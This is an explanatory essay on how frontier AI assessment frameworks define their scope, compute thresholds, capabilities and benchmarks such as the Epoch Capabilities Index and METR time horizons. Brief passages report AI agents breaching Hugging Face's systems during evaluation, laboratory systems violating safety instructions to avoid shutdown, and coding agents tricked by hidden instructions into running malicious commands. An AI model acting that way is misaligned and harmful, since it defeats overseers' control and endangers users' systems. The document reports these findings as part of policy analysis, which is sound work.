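# Frameworks for assessing the capabilities, risks and governance of frontier AI: how they are built and how their categories shape conclusions

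## What an assessment framework is and which bodies have built one

An assessment framework is the set of definitions, categories and rules of evidence that an expert group adopts before it reviews the research on a technology. Expert groups now report regularly on frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. They describe what the systems can do, what harm could follow and what governments and companies can do about it. Three international reports of this kind appeared in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a government summit in Britain. The other two came from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and a programme of the World Internet Conference, which has its headquarters in Beijing.

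### Assessment, evaluation and regulation

Evaluation means testing a particular model or system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference report (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines safety evaluation as work on a system's "capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, how several companies tested new models before release in 2025, could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Each of these results holds for one model under the conditions of one test.

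Regulation creates binding duties. For instance, providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents. A company risks a penalty for ignoring such a duty, but not for ignoring a panel of scientists.

In an expert assessment, an appointed group reviews the evaluations together with incident records, economic studies and other research, and tells policymakers which conclusions this evidence supports and where it is insufficient. The group does not normally run tests or issue rules. UN News (2026) describes the UN Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

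Weaknesses in the tests therefore carry over into the assessments that rely on them. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. Assessors cannot make up for missing data by reading the available results more carefully.

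The definitions also don't fit every case neatly. The UN Panel devoted its first thematic brief to a single security incident. Qiao and colleagues reviewed other people's findings and also scored how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information and 22 indicators. These scores are new measurements, so readers have to judge the indicators as well as the sources.

### Why definitions come first

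The question "Is frontier AI dangerous?" has no answer until somebody defines AI, frontier and danger.

The UN Panel defines AI broadly as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, and that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) objects that this wording leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He traces the omission through earlier definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act, and expects it to carry over into the policies that governments base on the report. His criticism of the definition is fair, and lawmakers who copy only the definition will repeat the omission. The criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, where the Panel also writes that private firms make many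 of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

The term "frontier" is just as open to interpretation. Qiao and colleagues include models that lead in a specialised domain, along with agents and robots built on such models. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. On a plain reading, AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, could count as frontier AI under the first definition but not the second.

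Whether AI is dangerous depends on what "dangerous" means. If it means that people have already been harmed, the answer is yes, since Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. If it means that there is a high chance of catastrophe, the answer is less clear, since Qiao and colleagues consider the conditions that could trigger one insufficiently understood. Two careful panels could therefore read the same studies and agree on the facts, yet one could report "yes" and the other "unknown".

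### The three bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* is the oldest of the three projects. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started it in November 2023. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues list China, India and the EU among the nominators, but not the United States. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

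For the second edition the team narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio's foreword explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of the UN Panel. The 2026 edition has no chapter on privacy because of this division of labour, not because the team concluded that privacy matters less.

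An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions of AI, then recommended the creation of a scientific panel to give those discussions a factual basis (Minkara, 2026). Member states agreed to create the UN Panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly set its terms on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may be UN employees. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country; the first two are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel's remit covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of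 AI but excludes military uses.

The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but members disagreed over the appointments. In February 2026 member states approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that she also complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres said the names came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Two US academics sit on the Panel despite their government's vote.

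The Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, with findings in seven domains ranging from AI science and the economy to human rights, culture and child safety. It presented the report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states took part.

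The Panel has since published two thematic briefs. The first, released unedited on 21 September 2026, examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's press notice for the brief, Bengio names three conditions that combined in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The second brief, published in November, covers how countries can build their own AI capacity. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), stresses that developing frontier models is only one of several routes.

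The World Internet Conference report has no collective mandate from governments. The Conference became an international organisation in July 2022. Its six initiators were the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, two Chinese internet bodies, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Zhijiang Lab. Its AI committee has more than 190 experts, according to China Daily (2025). The committee's safety programme released an earlier report, on a global framework for AI safety, in November 2025. In March 2026, the programme presented a draft framework for the new report to more than 50 experts in Beijing, who discussed its structure (World Internet Conference, 2026). The report was published in November.

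Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme. Contributors come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and from UNESCO's regional office, the British Standards Institution and the network Smart Africa. The writing group comes only from Renmin University, Zeng's institute, the Conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Like the UN Panel, the group excluded military uses.

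Some people worked on more than one project. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the Panel and were senior advisers to the report. Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed the report informally, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of its chapters and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. The UN Panel also cites Bengio and colleagues as a source. Because of these overlaps, agreement among the three reports does not amount to three independent confirmations.

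All three projects are likely to continue. The UN Panel's first comprehensive report should appear in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, before the first members' term ends in February 2029. The World Internet Conference plans an annual series. As of early December 2026, no date for a third edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appears to be public. The next summit in the Bletchley series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

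### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Panel describes its work in almost the same words. Under this rule, experts describe the options and the likely consequences of each, but leave the choice to governments because it involves values and interests as well as facts.

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*, for example, compares proprietary models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to the Panel, outsiders gain a medium degree of control over an open-weight model, while its developer keeps almost no ability to prevent misuse. A minister deciding whether to restrict or subsidise such models needs to know both things, though the comparison does not settle which to do.

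Panels find it hard to assess without advising. In the same report the Panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" to make up for the narrow range of languages and cultures that AI systems reflect. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel's November brief advised choosing technology according to the problem, the available resources and national priorities. Both statements are advice, though few governments would object to them. A panel can also influence policy without giving advice, by covering one problem in a chapter and another in a footnote.

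Bengio and colleagues follow a similar rule and make no specific policy recommendations. Qiao and colleagues, who are not bound by an intergovernmental mandate, call for joint action in five areas, including comparable safety evaluations and shared incident reporting.

People most often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the model for such bodies, and it uses nearly the same phrase for its own reports. The UN Panel is only partly like it. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, compares the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, but they do not approve the UN Panel's findings. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review, while the UN Panel reports every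 year and has to do largely without it. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the Panel, which the richer countries "fervently opposed". He also doubts that the Panel can stay free of industry influence, since four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms.

### The decisions a framework's authors take

Whatever their mandate, the authors of an assessment face much the same decisions. These have a natural order, because each answer narrows the next.

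1. Which AI systems does the assessment cover? A boundary around general-purpose models leaves out evidence that a boundary around all leading systems would let in.
2. What counts as a capability, and how should the authors measure it? A system may do more when its testers allow it tools and time.
3. What counts as a risk, and what makes one risk more serious than another? Authors have to weigh likelihood against severity, often with little data on either.
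4. Into which categories should the risks go? Bengio and colleagues group them mainly by how harm arises, Qiao and colleagues by the area in which it is felt.
5. Which governance levers should the authors describe, and how should they connect them to the findings? A governance lever is any means by which a government, company or international body can reduce a risk or secure a benefit.
6. What evidence is good enough to include, and how do the authors settle their disagreements, when waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late?

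## Deciding which AI systems the assessment covers

A panel first has to decide which AI systems to assess. It can choose them by how many different tasks a system performs, how good it is compared with the best, how much computation its training took, how large its developer is, or how people use it. The three international reports rely mainly on the first two criteria. Lawmakers need a criterion that a company can check for itself, so they have mostly used training computation.

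### Generality

Bengio and colleagues count a model or system as general-purpose if it can do many kinds of work and does not specialise in "one specific function or domain". They contrast it with narrow AI, which does one job or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The UN Panel's definition is slightly broader and also includes systems that people can adapt to a wide variety of tasks.

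A practical reason to separate task-specific from general-purpose AI is that a regulator can test a task-specific program on the one job it does. The Panel finds that task-specific AI for medical diagnosis fits within existing healthcare rules. A chatbot is harder to test because nobody can list in advance what people will ask it. One in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, although the Panel considers general-purpose systems suited to healthcare paperwork and wants guardrails against inadvertent clinical use.

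Powerful specialised systems are harder to classify. A plain reading of the definition in Bengio and colleagues would exclude AlphaFold, but their own list of general-purpose AI includes AlphaFold 3, along with image generators and robot controllers. They explain that a model of protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design new peptides. These tasks all belong to molecular biology, so the example is hard to reconcile with the words "one specific function or domain". Including such models is still useful, because they matter to any chapter on biological risks.

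The UN Panel focuses on general-purpose AI but also covers task-specific AI. Its finding that AI brings measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture is explicitly about "purpose-built, task-specific AI". One of its examples is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and is used by over 3 million researchers. If the panel had covered only general-purpose systems, it would have had to leave out much of this evidence of AI's benefits.

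### Capability relative to the best systems

Frontier AI is a relative term. Bengio and colleagues treat it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Qiao and colleagues use a wider definition that also includes specialised models, agents and robots, and they set no fixed threshold for parameter count or training compute. In their definition, the boundary also depends on deployment conditions, including a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. A model could therefore become part of a frontier system when someone connects it to a laboratory robot.

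Capability is closer to what a panel cares about than any feature of the training process, and a definition based on it still applies when training methods change. But someone has to measure capability and decide how close to the best systems a system must be to count, and neither report gives a number for this.

An assessment could define the frontier by a capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The method requires no assumptions about training compute. The UN Panel reproduces a scale of this type, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A panel could define the frontier as every model within ten points of the best score, which at that pace covers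 roughly the last eight months of progress.

A rule based on test scores would have its own gaps. The score is available only after training, and developers can tune a model to the tests. A protein-structure predictor would have no meaningful score.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical values) by the number of tokens (text fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ operations.

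Developers choose both quantities before training begins, so they know in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold. This is the best argument for such thresholds, because no one can test a model's capabilities before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) links training compute to risk. Larger training runs have produced more capable models, and many of their capabilities also have harmful uses. People also rely more heavily on capable models, which makes failures more serious.

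European Union law uses compute at two levels. The AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission added a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model can meet that test and still fall outside the definition because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

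Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In the Act, this term means large-scale harm from the most capable models, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread deployment. A model belongs in the stricter group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model lacks such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, for instance because of its benchmark results or number of users.

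California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, has a simpler rule. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 53 has no presumption to rebut and no procedure for adding a capable model that falls below the threshold. A state department must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

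In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. An assessment using California's definition would therefore have missed most of that year's models from a leading developer.

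However, the statement says only "most", and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that it is compatible with higher figures for Anthropic's strongest models. The threshold may still cover those models.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The UN Panel's first brief was about the same incident.

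The 10²⁶ threshold becomes outdated because developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and less than 3 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is also below the EU's threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵. At sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

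A fixed threshold for training compute covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The research group Epoch AI notes that few people have analysed how many models will exceed such thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, but AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

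The compute threshold is now the subject of a political dispute in the United States. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that classes models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover far smaller companies. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

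That comparison looks weak after Anthropic's disclosure a few days later, since any model that took under 10²⁶ exceeds 10²⁵ by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's prediction that the bill will reach more companies over time has better support, because it agrees with Kumar and Manning's forecast. McCandlish accepts that a lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

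Training compute also does not measure capabilities that come from other sources. Developers can let a model work longer on each question, which uses computing power after training. They can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Although a student cannot advance the frontier, it can give people with little money access to capabilities that were recently at the frontier.

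Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a basis for common limits on AI development. Because it reflects what the computing achieved, it would go out of date more slowly than a count of operations. But it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

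Compute is therefore most useful as a first filter, followed by capability tests. EU law roughly works this way, but California's does not. The three international panels lose little by leaving compute out of their definitions, because they impose no duties and so no company has to know in advance whether it is covered.

### Developer size and use

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This threshold spares universities and start-ups the cost of compliance, but it has little to do with danger, since a small team can download a model and remove its safeguards. An assessment limited to large developers would still cover most of the leading systems, since the UN Panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models.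 It would leave out the people who adapt those models afterwards.

A system's use is a better guide to harm than its training compute. A separate part of the EU's AI Act classifies systems by use, and those for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring count as high-risk whatever their training compute. But a general-purpose model has no fixed use when its developer releases it, so a panel that waited for the use to become clear would always be late. The international reports sort some of their findings by use but, except for military use, hardly ever decide what to cover on that basis.

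### The model or the deployed system

Each of these boundaries can go around a model or the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. SB 53 applies to models. The EU has separate rules for models and for systems, and Qiao and colleagues include both in one definition.

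The UN Panel takes the firmest position. It holds that the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system, including the model, its tools, its environment and its users. Several findings elsewhere in its report support this:

- Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. They hid instructions in documentation and code that the agents read, so the weakness would not appear in a test that gave the model only clean questions.
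- Further training after the first stage made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt added up to another 27%. One base model can thus be much more or much less persuasive depending on how somebody sets it up.
- In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chat interface raised scores in mathematics practice by 48%, while a tutoring version that gave guided hints raised them by 127%. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the standard version underperformed, and the tutoring version reduced this effect.

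The Panel adds that tests of a single agent cannot detect risks that emerge when several agents interact.

Evaluating deployed systems is much more work, though. One model may end up in thousands of products, many of which do not exist when the developer releases it. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot see what others have built. A model test gives an early indication of what those products might be able to do. The Panel's own evidence also doesn't meet its standard. Its opening chart shows scores on question sets such as GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, which provide no information about users or working conditions. The Panel is right about where harm arises, but assessors will also need model tests while system-level evidence is this limited.

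### Military uses

The General Assembly excluded military uses from the UN Panel's scope, so the Panel's report does not address autonomous weapons. The Panel interprets this exclusion as also covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that it concerns the military domain.

This leaves misuse by non-State actors, such as terrorist groups or individuals. The Panel finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the actual extent of the risk. The assessment omits state weapons programmes, although states have the most money, trained staff and access to materials. The Panel's account is therefore not an estimate of the total chemical or biological risk from AI.

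The line is also hard to apply because it depends on who is acting, not on the technology. The same model can answer the same question for a student, an army laboratory or a group that a government secretly supports. The Panel's scope statement has no rule for secretly supported groups.

Frameworks differ on whether they cover military AI. Qiao and colleagues chose to leave out military settings, though they call them an important part of AI safety governance. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Bengio and colleagues do not exclude military AI in their scope statement, and their findings on cyberattacks include state-associated groups.

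### Four systems under five definitions

Four example systems show the differences. Suppose that a leading chatbot model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is within the range Anthropic disclosed. The protein-structure predictor is the best in its field but took less than 10²³. The agent runs on an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations and is some months behind the leaders. The small distilled model is the one from the earlier calculation, at about 7 × 10²³. All four have civilian uses. The EU row shows only the stricter group of models with systemic risk.

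| Definition | Leading chatbot model | Protein-structure predictor | Agent on an open-weight model | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | In | In, because people can adapt it to related tasks | In | In, but not among the most capable systems, which are the focus |
| UN Panel | In | In, as task-specific AI | In | In |
| Qiao and colleagues | In | In, as a leader in a specialised domain | Unclear: depends on whether the underlying model is still at the frontier | Out |
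| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In, by presumption | Out | Out, unless the Commission designates the model | Out, unless the Commission designates it |
| California's SB 53 | Out | Out | Out | Out |

All four fall outside California's definition, and the chatbot model would need twice the training compute to meet it. In the EU, the open-weight model and the distilled model still count as general-purpose AI models, so their providers have lighter duties.

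The agent is the hardest case to classify. Its tools let it act in the world, but they add nothing to the underlying model's training compute, so they don't affect whether the model meets either compute threshold. If somebody used the agent to screen job applicants, the EU's rules on high-risk uses could apply. Qiao and colleagues name agents explicitly, but only those built on frontier models, and they don't specify how far behind the leading models a model may fall before it no longer counts as frontier.

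A panel can also use evidence from outside the scope it has set. Qiao and colleagues draw partly on statistics of publicly recorded AI incidents, and they define an incident as harm from the development, use or failure of any AI system. Read strictly, their scope excludes the small distilled model, but a fraud committed with it could still appear in the figures they use to describe frontier risk.

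## Defining capability and choosing how to measure it

After choosing its systems, a panel has to say what they can do. Under a usable definition, a system has a capability if it succeeds on a given class of tasks, at a stated rate, with stated tools and effort, including computing time, money and the number of attempts. For example, the statement "the model fixes 80% of small bugs in Python programs, with a code editor and one try per bug" gives these details, so another team could repeat the test. Nobody can check the statement "this model can program", because it leaves out which programs, how often the model succeeds and what help it gets.

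### Capability, test scores, propensity and usefulness

A test score is evidence of a capability, as an exam mark is evidence of knowledge, but it covers only one set of questions, asked in one way. Bengio and colleagues report that adding irrelevant information to maths problems can significantly reduce a model's accuracy. A score on the problems without the added information would be correct, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model handles problems as people actually meet them.

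Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a toxin has a low propensity to help, but it may still be capable of helping. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because the refusals a tester sees may disappear once somebody downloads the model and removes its safeguards. The UN Panel reports that AI systems in laboratories violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. That is mainly a finding about propensity, although a system must also be capable of an action to show a tendency towards it.

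An AI system's usefulness depends on the people and organisations around it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. In another, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality. A ministry forecasting productivity needs studies like these, but capability tests are more useful to one worried about cyberattacks, since attackers don't need well-documented code.

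### When does a model have a capability?

Philosophers have long asked what it means for a person to be able to do something they are not doing. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this work to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they propose that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that gives a poor answer to a badly worded prompt may still be able to give a good one, just as a sleeping pianist can still play the piano.

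It is unclear what "trying" means for a program, so testers approximate it by improving the prompt, adding examples and tools, or training the model further on the task. Each step makes failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it removes another possible explanation. But with enough further training, a model learns to do things it could not do before, and nobody has a sharp criterion for whether the training revealed a capability or created it.

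The psychologist Chaz Firestone noted in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a person or machine may fail a test because of a limit unrelated to the ability in question, such as poor eyesight in a reading test. A fair comparison therefore has to give both sides suitable conditions.

A sensible rule for risk assessment is to count as a capability whatever a plausible user could get the model to do at a realistic cost. Capability then depends partly on the user's budget, because the same trained model can do better when the user pays for more computation. Bengio and colleagues show results for a model called s1, whose scores in competition mathematics and PhD-level science rose substantially when it could use more computation per answer.

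### Construct validity

Even a carefully run test may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure and not something else. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or skill at software engineering.

Humanity's Last Exam measures how well a model answers academic questions that earlier models got wrong. This is narrower than expert knowledge, though the test's name suggests the outer limit of human knowledge. It has 2,500 questions on subjects from chemistry to law. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that its makers selected questions by testing them against the best language models of the time. Early scores were therefore low partly by design.

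A test's validity also depends on what readers want to conclude from it. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can exceed doctors' diagnostic accuracy in specific simulated settings but lack the reliability and consistency that real clinics require. These simulations may be a valid test of reasoning about written cases but a poor test of medical practice.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run and their scores are easy to compare over time, so they dominate the capability chapters of expert assessments.

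The main weakness of these tests is saturation. When the best models get nearly everything right, scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of undergraduate-level knowledge that researchers replaced with harder ones such as Humanity's Last Exam. According to the UN Panel, top scores on that exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, the best models answer around 95% of the questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in the Panel's report of July 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts it at 94% by September.

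GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. For a model with a true success rate of 95%, chance gives a margin of error of about three points either way, so a model that scores 96% may be no better than one that scores 94%.

Scores on different benchmarks also have no common unit. A ten-point gain on MMLU and a ten-point gain on FrontierMath are different amounts of progress, and the percentages don't show which is larger.

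### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. With a steepness of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a model 20 points above the difficulty on the index should score 88%, and one 40 points above it 98%. The formula thus allows for saturation, since the first 20 points add 38 percentage points to the score and the next 20 add only 10. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all known scores at once.

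Epoch AI combines roughly 40 benchmarks in this way. It fixes the scale by setting GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. In the UN Panel's chart, scores have risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate of 8.1.

A score of 174 has no meaning outside the scale, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to anything outside them, but this also makes it harder to interpret. The size of a point depends on the formula as well as on the models. The index also reflects the choice of benchmarks, which lean towards what developers and researchers consider important. Two models with the same score may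 have quite different strengths, so an assessor interested in biological risk would have to go back to the individual benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI capability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

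Nguyen and Fithian describe the calculation for the version METR used until the autumn of 2026:

1. METR collected 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, with a program that scores each result automatically.
2. Software engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it had no valid measurement, which was the case for 29% of the tasks, it used an expert's value instead.
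3. The AI agent attempted each task several times. METR's usual number is six.
4. METR fitted a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. The horizon is the time at which this curve crosses the chosen success rate, usually 50%.

On this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

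The original paper found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the UN Panel's chart, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months at first and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. Annual growth is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so the slower rate means about 3.5-fold growth a year and the faster one about 6.1-fold. Starting from two hours, the horizon after two years would be about 25 hours (three working days) at the slower rate and about 74 hours (nine working days) at the faster one.

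### What the success rate does

The length of task that AI agents can handle depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, a figure based on 80% success. Elsewhere they give a figure of just over two hours, based on 50% success. Readers of the main reports could easily mistake this difference for disagreement among experts.

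The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons was wider still in 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May that year, which put the best public models at about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio here is about eight, or three doublings, so at 4.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches any given length almost 14 months after the 50% horizon does.

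Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much further. If one curve runs through both of those points, it crosses 99% at about 44 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend too much on the method and on any broken tasks. The calculation still shows why an agent with a 12-hour horizon can need close supervision. Bengio and colleagues warn that even an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

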